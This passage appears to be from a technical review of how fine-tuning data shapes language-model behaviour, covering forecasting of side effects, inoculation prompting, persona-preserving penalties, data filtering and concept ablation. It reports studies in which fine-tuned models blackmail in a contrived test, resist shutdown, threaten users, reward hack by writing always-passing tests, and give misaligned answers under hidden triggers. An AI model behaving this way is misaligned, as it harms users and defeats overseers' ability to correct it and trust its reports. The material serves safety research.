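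*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports similar inheritance in a version of Google's Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning. The model was confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both behaviours, while deleting the prompts and their answers did not. This would make sense if the new answers act as counterexamples to the habits of the model that wrote the original ones, since after deletion that model's answers are the only ones left.

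The average scores in the spillover matrix can't show whether the model learned a trait or one of its confounds. That would take conflict cases, where the two would lead to different answers, and the matrix contains none. For example, if the cooperative answers in the training data happen to be blunt, a developer could test whether the fine-tuned model chooses a blunt refusal to cooperate or a polite offer to help. The drop in agreeableness suggests that this test might be worth running.

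The matrix has the same gap in the chemist example. If a developer fine-tuned one model to sound Victorian and another to sound French, the matrix would show whether training either trait makes the other more likely, but not which trait a model learns when every training answer has both. The developer would learn more by training a different model on the 300 answers and asking it who governs its country, since the same data tend to have similar effects across models.

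The judge is probably a minor problem for these results. When the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5, rescore 1,200 answers, its scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.92 overall, but as low as 0.69 for individual traits. They only spot-checked agreement with human raters. The use of a single random seed per run is a bigger concern. If retraining changes the results for traits, as it sometimes did for closely matched features in the Redwood study, some cells of the matrix would vary between runs, and no forecaster could predict them reliably.

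## Forecasting side effects from the dataset or a trial run

A forecast based on a trait's name leaves out the training examples, whose wording, format and author can all affect what a model learns. A developer who has the dataset can ask a language model to read it, run it through the model before fine-tuning, or do a small trial fine-tuning run and inspect the result. To test these methods, researchers need many datasets with known side effects, and until recently they had only dozens.

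### A collection of surprising datasets

Ye and colleagues built a collection of 6,575. Each dataset has about 150 prompts with answers, and each raises one of eight target behaviours in Qwen3-1.7B. The behaviours include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, favouring academic careers and answering as a person of the nineteenth century. An automated search proposed the candidates, and judge models that took no part in the search then scored them on three criteria:

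- **Elicitation.** The fine-tuned model must show the behaviour more often than the original did.
- **Naturalness.** The dataset should read like ordinary post-training data. A judge compared datasets in pairs, and the results gave each one a rating, as in chess. Many rated as high as real data from Tülu 3.
- **Surprisingness.** Somebody who reads the dataset should not expect the side effect. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each read it and picked one of the eight behaviours, and the score is the share that picked wrongly.

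Only the first criterion decided the final selection, so the collection also contains many unsurprising datasets. For 20% of the datasets, all three versions of GPT-5.6 missed the target behaviour. One of these consists of everyday questions with no sign of distress, yet the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

Some of the effects may be ordinary drift. Ye and colleagues found that random post-training data pushed some behaviours past the threshold they had set, so a second release, with 18 behaviours, also requires a dataset's effect to be clearly larger than the effects in 40 models trained on such data. Most datasets still have several side effects under this stricter rule. In a sample from the second release, datasets that reproduced their target behaviour also induced, on average, four of the other 17.

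The effects often carry over to other models. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five models. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effect GPT-5.6 had predicted and 53% for those that all three versions had missed. A trial run on a different model is therefore less reliable for datasets whose effects are hard to predict by reading them.

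### Researchers against a language model

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to forecast the side effects of 64 datasets, eight per behaviour. They excluded four who failed an attention check, which was a dataset that openly displayed its behaviour. The other 21 judged eight datasets each, making 168 forecasts in total. Participants saw ten examples from each dataset, could open the rest, and chose one of the eight behaviours. The median time was 2.6 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol chose from the same eight behaviours after reading each dataset in full.

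The study was designed to count only the target behaviour as correct. After finding that every one of the 64 datasets induced at least one other behaviour, Ye and colleagues also accepted those:

| | Target behaviour only | Any induced behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | 12.5% | at least 67% |

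Nobody tested the forecaster in the last row, but its scores can be calculated from the counts, because 43 of the 64 datasets made the fine-tuned model resist shutdown. Under the second rule, this forecaster would have beaten the researchers without looking at the data. GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from how common shutdown resistance was, since 44 of the 56 extra answers that the second rule counted as correct were "resists shutdown". The first column is the better comparison, and GPT-5.6 Sol still has a large lead there.

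Ye and colleagues chose equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two and all three versions of GPT-5.6 had identified, so those three versions were right half the time by design. The 57% therefore doesn't estimate how well GPT-5.6 would do on a developer's own data. People found much the same datasets hard. Under the second rule, they scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three versions got right and 5 points above chance on datasets that all three got wrong.

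The researchers and the model also knew that one of the eight listed behaviours would appear, whereas a developer usually has no such list. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and listed up to four side effects in its own words. A judge found a full match with the target behaviour for 19% of the collection, a partial match for 37%, and no match at all for another 19%. Such a forecast requires only the dataset and can include a feature that nobody thought to test, but the developer still has to find out which guesses, if any, are right.

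### Will a particular failure appear?

Developers often want to know something narrower, such as whether a dataset will make a model more sycophantic. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected over 5,000 such questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. The answer to a question is yes if fine-tuning on the dataset significantly increases the failure rate on a multiple-choice test, and increases it more than harmless fine-tuning does. The researchers tested forecasters on the five strongest models and on datasets the forecasters had not been trained on.

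Frontier models did badly when simply asked for a probability. They were scored on the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure appeared than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and those forecasting their own behaviour did worse than guessing.

This looks inconsistent with GPT-5.6's success in Ye and colleagues' study, but the tasks differ. There, the model knew that the dataset had a side effect and only had to say which. Here, it had to judge whether an effect would be large enough to count, and only about 22% were. A model could be fairly good at the first task and poor at the second. (Claude's trait-level forecasts were also weak, although those were about the order of the effects.)

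Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the forecast into four signals and combining them with logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c₀ + c₁α + c₂γ + c₃B + c₄b.

Here p is the forecast probability, and α is how often this failure appeared in earlier fine-tunes of other models. γ is a language model's rating of how coherently the dataset pushes towards the failure, and B is the highest γ across all 16 failures. b is how often the original model picks the bad answer, and the weights c come from the earlier fine-tunes. This forecaster scored 0.80. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for forecasting 22% for every case.

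The regression relies almost entirely on B, which can indicate that a dataset is risky but not which failure to expect. For example, if a dataset is rated 8 for sycophancy, 5 for deception and 2 for power-seeking, B is 8 for all three questions. The forecaster also can't identify new failures, because each one must be named in advance, with a description and test questions.

### Training a model to forecast its own answers

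Putting some training examples in the prompt can imitate fine-tuning with little compute, but earlier comparisons showed that this can predict the effects of fine-tuning poorly. One group of researchers tried to improve this method by training a model to answer, with the examples in its prompt, as it would after being fine-tuned on them.

In one training step, the researchers take two topics, such as career advice and finance, where the career dataset contains slightly bad advice. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the career dataset and ask the copy a finance question, such as how much to invest. The copy's answer might be to put everything into the stock market. They then give the original model a few of the career examples in its prompt, followed by the same question. At first, its answer might be a refusal to give unethical advice. The training error measures how far the original model's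 answer is from the copy's, and a gradient step makes the original model more likely to give the copy's answer.

The researchers used 100 topics, each of which supplied a fine-tuning dataset and test questions. They trained on the 2,500 pairings of datasets and questions from the first 50 topics and tested on the other 7,500, in which the dataset, the questions or both were new. A judge rated how harmful the forecast and real answers were from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the typical gap between the two ratings.

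The most informative baseline used the fine-tuned copies' real answers to each topic's questions but shuffled them among the datasets. Much like the drift forecast for traits, it therefore had the right average for finance questions but no information about which dataset the copy had learned from. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters beat this baseline in all three kinds of test.

A model with half a billion parameters did worse than the shuffled answers. This was partly because its forecasts had the wrong overall spread of harmfulness, but it still did worse when the researchers scored it by correlation. This is only weak evidence that small models can't learn to forecast themselves, because the model's answers hardly varied with the dataset it was fine-tuned on, so there was almost nothing to forecast beyond the average.

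People can also easily predict that training on bad advice leads to more bad advice, so the researchers tried harmless preferences and beliefs, such as how many books somebody reads or how they apologise. The method worked fairly well on a 14-billion-parameter model, but a person could still have guessed many of the links. For example, a model trained to express a wish to be an artist produced answers about handling stress with creative activities.

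In a less obvious example, a model fine-tuned on answers that used old German place names, such as Danzig, named Poland as the country suffering most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor. With the same examples in its prompt, the untrained model named Ukraine and Russia. The trained forecaster no longer gave this present-day answer, but it named Belgium and Montenegro, which didn't match the fine-tuned model's answer either.

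The researchers also tried to reproduce truly surprising cases, including nine from the earlier work with the bird names and others based on historical figures and broad personas. They failed in every model they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters, and suspect the models were too small. The method therefore remains untested on the cases where a developer would need it most. It could be tested on Ye and colleagues' collection, whose side effects appear in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and, in many cases, also in one with 14 billion.

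The method requires dozens of fine-tunes beforehand, but each forecast afterwards takes only one prompt. Its output is an ordinary answer, so a developer could show the model some of the French chemist's answers and ask who governs its country. The reply would forecast which feature the model learns, but only if the developer thinks to ask that question. The researchers suggest asking the trained model which kinds of question would bring out bad answers. This could reveal an unexpected feature, but they have not tested it.

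### Scoring the data with persona vectors

Other methods run the training data through the untrained model and use its activations. A persona vector is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a trait such as dishonesty, much like the misalignment direction that Li and colleagues computed. Runjin Chen and others proposed in 2025 that developers measure how far a dataset's activations lie along each vector, and flag suspicious datasets before training. If v is the vector for a trait and h is the average activation on a dataset, the score relative to a harmless control dataset is

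v · h(dataset) − v · h(control).

The developer needs a list of traits and access to the model's activations, and gets one score per trait. A trait missing from the list has no vector and therefore no score.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores predict misalignment. They first trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The datasets' scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose with wrongness, so at this stage the vectors seemed to predict misalignment well.

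A second experiment kept the false claim the same and varied how the training data presented it. For each of 12 facts, one dataset came from a model instructed to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. Another came from a model given a coherent story in which the false version was true. Neither dataset included those instructions. Training on the first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two datasets had similar scores on every persona vector. The scores reflected that the data were false, but did not predict how much misalignment the data would cause. Content filters were even less useful, flagging at most 2.2% of any of these datasets.

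In the first experiment, misalignment also tracked how strongly the original model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one. A developer can measure this preference before training, without a list of traits. But the method applies only to datasets of false statements, and it can't distinguish between the two presentations of one fact, because the original model's preference is the same for both. For those, the best predictor was how strongly the model still represented the true fact after training, which a developer can measure only once fine-tuning is finished.

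### Adding the dataset to the activations

A related method uses the average activation to change the model's answers instead of comparing that average with named traits. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations at the last token of each training example and multiplied the average by a strength α. They added the result to the model's activations while it answered test questions, before any fine-tuning, and used its answers as the forecast.

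They tried this on datasets that shift a model's preferences without mentioning the thing preferred. The figures below show how often Qwen3-14B named each as its favourite:

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

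The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but misses most of a very large effect, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also reported the best result over a range of strengths from 0 to 8. The choice of strength matters because the Reagan forecast often fell back to almost nothing at a strength of 3, where the model tends to produce nonsense. A developer who doesn't already know the real effect may not know which strength gives the best forecast.

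The method took about 450 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning. It requires the dataset, the model's activations and a set of test questions, and it outputs answers. For the chemist, the average would combine French, nineteenth-century, chemistry and "carbolic" in one vector, and the altered model's reply about its government might show which feature dominates. In the Redwood study, however, the size of a feature in the activations predicted what probes learned better than what fine-tuned models learned.

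Both activation methods depend on somebody choosing the right traits or questions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a pipeline that could avoid this for datasets of better and worse answers. It uses interpretability methods to find candidate concepts that separate the better answers from the worse ones, and a person then decides which ones the model should learn. This could reveal a feature nobody had listed. But if several concepts separate the answers equally well, the list alone can't show which one the model will learn.

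### Reading a finished fine-tune

When reading the data isn't enough, a developer can run a small fine-tune and look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that the topic of a narrow fine-tune is visible even when the model reads unrelated text. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

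δ = average of (activation after − activation before).

They interpreted δ in two ways. First, they converted it into the words it most resembles, which for a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "options" and "high". Second, they added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, which made its text resemble the training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking started writing about cake in reply to an unrelated request.

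To check that people weren't just seeing what they expected, Minder and colleagues gave these results to a language-model agent that had no access to the training data but could send the models up to five prompts. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, and most of the details for 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the broad purpose for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

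Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by shifting towards baking all the time, because there are no examples on other subjects where the shift would increase its error. A learned behaviour can spread beyond its topic for the same reason. To test this explanation, the researchers undid the shift along δ in three fine-tuned models. All three got worse at predicting their training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

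Mixing in unrelated text should then weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten training samples weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. Some models also learned the intended facts less well, which partly explains the weaker trace.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily interpretability methods could find the quirk still varied widely with the training method, the data and the original model. With one method, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in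 two, and made little difference in four. Quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers built them into the model's normal post-training data, which is closer to how accidental side effects arise.

Reading a trace requires the model before and after fine-tuning, but not the training data or a list of traits. Because the output is words and text, it can reveal a feature nobody thought to test. It does not show which of several confounded features the model will follow, and in the chemist example a trace could contain all four. A developer could use the trace to decide which conflict cases to write, then test the same trial model on them.

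## Steering the choice through data and prompts

Suppose a trial run shows that the chemist model has learned both nationality and era, and the developer wants only the era. Counterexamples such as answers by German chemists of 1850 would help, but the developer may have only the original 300 answers. In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps those answers but adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, such as "You are French," to every training prompt. The developer then uses the model without that instruction.

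### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* with two features that always occurred together in the training data. They rewrote every answer to a set of English mathematics questions in all-caps Spanish. They then fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these answers, each with a different system prompt, and tested all three with a prompt not used in training, "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise."

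| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The first copy learned both traits, so it almost never showed one alone. The other two mostly showed only the trait their instruction had left out, although no training answer had one trait without the other. The separation was less clean when the test prompt omitted "Be concise", and the copy trained with the Spanish instruction then answered in capitalised English only 35% of the time.

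Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less error for training to correct. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time under a neutral prompt and 98% of the time when told to. The instruction then reduces the probability of the wrong language from 0.99 to 0.02. As in the logistic regression example, the first gradient step therefore pushes towards Spanish about fifty times less strongly, while the push towards capitals stays the same. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the prompt, rather than a stronger feature, removes the error.

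If this is right, an instruction should work only when the model already connects it with the trait. To test this, the researchers first taught a model to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned the model on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish under the Bob prompt. Without the first stage, the same fine-tuning made the model answer in German under the Bob prompt too.

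Inoculation can also limit how far a behaviour spreads. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code and the odd tastes in music and art. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it without the instruction, so they had learned the narrow behaviour. A nearly neutral instruction about writing code for users had no such effect, but a similar one that mentioned subtle errors in the code did. Betley and colleagues' control, in which the user asks for insecure code for teaching, probably works the same way, because the request already explains the insecure code.

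### Choosing the instruction

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the same idea on a planted correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

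The researchers added a sentence to the training prompts stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. The best version of this sentence recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Similar sentences about food or shoe size worked much worse. Warning the model only at test time made little difference.

Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly change how well it works. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose an instruction without fine-tuning on each one. They measured how strongly each candidate brought out the unwanted behaviour in the original model, and compared this with how well it worked in training. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for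 toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and programs that cheat on their tests.

They also give a rough formula for the level of a trait after training, measured under a normal prompt:

T(after) ≈ T₀ + k (T* − Tₛ).

T₀ is the original model's level under a normal prompt, Tₛ is its level with the instruction, and T* is the level in the training answers. k is the share of the learned change that carries over from the training prompt to the normal one.

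In this example with invented scores out of 100, brevity is the unwanted trait and playfulness is the wanted one. The original model scores 10 for brevity, or 70 when told to be brief, and the training answers score 80. If k is 0.9, the trained model scores 10 + 0.9 × (80 − 70) = 19 for brevity. For playfulness, the original model scores 20 with or without the brevity instruction, and the training answers again score 80, so the trained model scores 20 + 0.9 × (80 − 20) = 74. If the instruction had also raised the original model's playfulness to 60, the trained model would score only 20 + 0.9 × (80 − 60) = 38.

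When GPT-4.1 mini was trained on playful, brief answers with prompts that asked for brevity, it learned most of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness kept it from learning either trait, since playful answers tend to be empathetic. For the chemist, "You are French" should leave the era to be learned. "You are Louis Pasteur" would supply nationality, era and profession, so the model might learn none of them.

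### Whether the trait is gone or only tied to the prompt

Every inoculated example contains the same instruction, so the instruction is itself a confounded feature. The rule "use Spanish and capitals when the prompt contains this sentence" also fits every example. A model that learned this rule would show neither the wanted nor the unwanted trait under normal prompts, but would show both whenever the instruction or something similar appeared. In the formula, k would be close to zero for every trait.

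Some evidence suggests this is not the whole explanation. Wichers and colleagues measured k for eight traits in GPT-4.1 mini and found it consistently close to 1, though slightly lower for large effects. Irrelevant instructions also generally did much worse than relevant ones, although they tie behaviour to a fixed sentence just as well.

Other results fit the objection better. Adding the same irrelevant sentence to every training prompt sometimes suppresses traits by itself. Rewording the inoculation instruction from one example to the next often restores the wanted trait, but it usually restores some of the unwanted one too. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also weakened capitalisation, which Tan and colleagues could not explain.

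The cheating programs are also hard to explain by surprise alone. No instruction made the original Qwen 2 base model cheat, yet training with those instructions still reduced cheating. The model may have learned the link between instruction and cheating during fine-tuning. (The instructions could also have made cheating more likely without making it common enough to show up in the samples.)

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested the objection by changing the prompts used to evaluate inoculated models. On three datasets, including insecure code, inoculation prevented misaligned answers to the standard questions. But the models gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was the inoculation instruction or a harmless sentence of similar form. Even sentences that meant the opposite of the instruction could have this effect.

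The teaching frame has the same weakness. Tan and colleagues found that, when prompted with "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", a model trained with that frame gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model gave none. Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 with similar cues. Betley and colleagues' result therefore holds only for prompts that don't resemble the training data.

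Diluting harmful data can hide misalignment too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. The ordinary conversations contradict the rule "always be misaligned", but the mixed data still fits "be misaligned when the prompt looks like code".

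In another dataset, 20% of the examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Even after further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, models trained on insecure code could still give misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues.

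Inoculation left less conditional misalignment when the model being trained had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning, but neither change removed it completely. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a stratified version of the method narrows the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait and preserves the wanted traits.

A developer can look for leftover triggers with the five kinds of system prompt used in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026): the original instruction, rewordings of it, its negation, harmless sentences that share its keywords, and irrelevant sentences. The developer measures how much each prompt raises the unwanted trait above its level under a neutral prompt, then subtracts the rise that the same prompt causes in the original model. For example, if the negated instruction raises misaligned answers from 2% to 30% in the trained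 model and from 0% to 1% in the original, the strength of that trigger is 28 − 1 = 27 percentage points.

### Distance from the default persona

Fine-tuning under a fixed system prompt doesn't always tie the trained behaviour to that prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes that a model's default persona, the one it shows without a system prompt, also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that elicits a persona close to the default changes the default persona too, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts. The effect is more local when the prompt elicits a more distant persona.

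To measure distance, the researchers ran 10,000 web texts through the original model under each system prompt. They recorded the activations at the last input token and averaged them over the texts, which gives a vector μ for each prompt. The distance of a prompt from the default is

d = 1 − cos(μ(prompt), μ(default)),

averaged over a band of middle layers. They measured the narrowness of a learned behaviour as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, leaving out prompts that explicitly ask for it. For example, a model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% under others has a narrowness of 50 points.

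The experiments covered 120 fine-tuned models, using two original models, 15 system prompts and four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how answers are scored). Behaviours trained under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The distances came from the original models, so a developer could use them to compare prompts before fine-tuning.

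Distant prompts could differ in some other way that explains the correlation, so the researchers also changed the distances. In one intervention, they fine-tuned a model on one behaviour without a system prompt, then on another behaviour with a system prompt. The first stage generally moved the later prompts closer to the default, and the second behaviour spread further. For instance, after training on goblins first, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. This intervention changes a lot besides distance, because the first stage also teaches a new behaviour.

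The other intervention is cleaner. The researchers first trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a particular prompt exactly as it would with no system prompt, then taught it the target behaviour. For a prompt describing a playful mentor, this lowered the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero for reward hacking, and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy. Goblin mentions stayed fairly narrow, falling from 61.9 points to 51.3.

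A control experiment matched two unrelated personas to each other, which left the mentor's distance almost unchanged. Narrowness still fell by 9 points for sycophancy and rose by 7.5 points for reward hacking. Distance probably has a causal role, but other effects of training can change narrowness by about as much as the smaller differences in the main experiment.

Distance can help rank training prompts by how narrowly a behaviour will generalise, but the researchers warn against treating it as a calibrated forecast. It can't be used to predict, for example, that the behaviour will appear in 20% of answers under other prompts. The relationship between distance and generalisation is also stronger for some behaviours than for others. The experiments cover only fixed system prompts, not contexts that build up over a conversation.

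### Keeping the default persona unchanged

The same work introduces persona-preserving regularization, which adds a penalty to the usual training error:

total error = task error + D(original model ‖ fine-tuned model).

The task error is measured with the training prompt, but the penalty compares the original and fine-tuned models without a system prompt. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p / q) over the possible answers, where p is an answer's probability in the original model and q is its probability in the fine-tuned one. D is zero if the two models behave the same. If the original model mentions goblins 1% of the time and the fine-tuned one 50%, and nothing else differs, D is 0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.5) + 0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.5), or about 0.64 nats.

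A simpler version, called replay, needs only extra data. The developer collects answers that the original model gives without a system prompt and mixes them into the training set. When Qwen3-4B learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", it hacked 69.5% of the time under other prompts. Replay reduced that rate to 9.2%, while hacking under the training prompt rose from 69.0% to 85.1%.

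In this kind of fine-tuning, the penalty changes how broadly a behaviour appears but not which feature the model learns. It would keep the chemist's nationality and era equally tied to the training prompt. It can also create the hidden triggers that Dubiński and colleagues warn about. When Llama-3.1-8B learned risky financial advice under a prompt containing a random code, the penalty cut the rate of misaligned answers from 49.3% to 4.6% when the code was absent, but the rate was still 61.3% when the code was present.

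Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose automatic grader accepted a test function written by the model, so the model could pass by writing a test that always succeeds. They used a version of the penalty adapted to reinforcement learning:

| Training | Correct solutions, no system prompt | Reward hacking, no system prompt | Reward hacking, prompt forbidding it |
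|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 43.3% | 41.8% | 53.6% |
| With inoculation prompting | 40.0% | 23.3% | 39.1% |
| With the persona penalty | 45.1% | 0% | 0% |

With the penalty, the hacking rate was only 0.2% even under the training prompt. The researchers suggest that the penalty made the model try the exploit too rarely for training to reward it, whereas example answers teach a behaviour directly. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs. The inoculation result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points for hacking without a system prompt. It comes from a single instruction, so a better one might have worked better.

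### Deleting examples or replacing their answers

Developers often try to remove an unwanted trait by deleting the examples that seem to teach it. Deletion can never rule out the unwanted rule, because any rule that fits all 300 chemistry answers also fits any 200 of them. It helps most when the deleted examples conflict with the rule the developer wants.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested deleting training examples to change seven behaviours that OLMo-3 7B shows after fine-tuning, such as using bold text or giving both sides of an issue. They scored about 25,000 examples from its training data for how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this did no better than removing examples at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

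Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less. Deleting every bold marker from the training text didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. Training on coding problems alone still brought out most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned many of these behaviours as part of an assistant persona before this training, and that almost any chat data elicits that persona. They used LoRA and a small sample of the full dataset, so full-scale training might give different results.

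Deletion worked well when the trait came from a separate source. Training on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations produced a model that gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the mixture reduced this rate to 13.9%. When a language model chose which half to remove, it found 97.3% of the risky examples, and the rate fell to zero. The zero rate was measured on the standard questions, so it doesn't rule out misaligned answers to questions about money.

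Engels and Nanda compared deletion with replacement in their work on Gemini's inherited habits. They fine-tuned a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, using 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. One set of answers came from a newer Gemini model and the other from OLMo's original training data. The fine-tuned model reproduced the blackmail and the confusion about the year only when it was trained on the Gemini answers.

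The researchers then used OLMo's answers for the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date and Gemini's for the rest, which removed the confusion about the year. Deleting the 734 prompts instead had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

Gemini's tendency to express distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong depended little on which model wrote the training answers, but it fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own training prompts to OLMo's. Blackmail was harder to trace to a specific part of the training data than confusion about dates. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts about refusals, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

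### Knowing the unwanted feature in advance

Inoculation prompting normally requires the developer to know the unwanted feature well enough to describe it. A developer who wants the model to learn the chemist's era but hasn't noticed the word "carbolic" in the data wouldn't think to ask for that word in the training prompt. Counterexamples and targeted deletion also require this knowledge, because somebody has to recognise the feature to write or find the examples. A developer can name the wanted feature in the prompt without knowing which other features compete with it.

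An instruction used in training can sometimes steer what a model learns even if it describes the unwanted behaviour only vaguely. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a secret trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code whose prompts did not. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the trigger appeared. Training with an instruction saying that the model behaves unusually, but only if something odd appears in the user's message, greatly reduced this effect, although the instruction identified neither the trigger nor the behaviour. An instruction that mentioned unusual behaviour but no trigger was much less effective, so the developer still had to suspect that the data contained a trigger.

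Developers can use persona-preserving regularization, or replace all the answers with another model's, without describing the unwanted feature. Regularization does require them to decide which prompt's behaviour to preserve. If they replace only a small set of answers, such as those to the 734 prompts about dates, they have to guess which prompts matter. The model that writes the new answers may also have unwanted habits of its own, which developers would have to test for.

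## Steering the choice by constraining the weight update

A developer can also leave the 300 chemistry answers and their prompts unchanged and restrict how training updates the weights. If fine-tuning can't make the model more French, it has to reduce the training error another way, such as by teaching the era. Training only the last layers also restricts the update, but it doesn't target a particular feature. The methods below try to block one feature without otherwise restricting training.

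### Deleting a concept during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. The developer first needs a direction v, of length 1, that represents the unwanted concept in the model's activations. Candidates come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time. Somebody then has to decide which candidates represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, each chosen layer replaces its activation h with

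h′ = h − (v · h) v,

which has no component along v. Strengthening the concept can't reduce the training error, because the rest of the model never receives it. After training, the developer stops deleting the concept and uses the model normally.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced the emergent misalignment caused by insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

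*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a related test with a planted confound. A classifier learns to recognise professions from a sparse autoencoder's features, using data in which profession and gender are correlated. The tester then sets the features that represent gender to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. A new way of training the autoencoder improved the scores at every setting for one small model, but only at some settings for another. Zeroing works cleanly only if the autoencoder gives gender its own features, because zeroing a feature that represents both gender and profession damages both.

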